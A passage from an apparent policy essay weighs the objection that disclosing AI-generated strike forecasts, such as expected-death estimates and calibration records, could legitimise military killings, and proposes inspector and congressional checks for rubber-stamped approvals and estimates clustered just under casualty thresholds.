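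The hardest objection to answer is that thorough disclosure may make killing easier. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) warns that AI can work as a "permission structure" for the targets it generates, and disclosure could strengthen that effect. An officer who sees 4.5 expected deaths, a reference class and a calibration record may feel that the hard thinking has been done. Weizman's account of the West Bank barrier suggests that critics could also end up arguing about the reference class when they should be asking whether to bomb at all.

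Officials can still use disclosed forecasts to legitimise killings, but they have done so with undisclosed forecasts too, and those are harder to challenge. The inspector should check whether officers approve nearly every strike regardless of what the disclosure contains, and whether estimates cluster just below the casualty threshold. Either pattern probably means that staff are filling in the form just to get permission. Congress should then ask why the strikes continue rather than try to improve the form.
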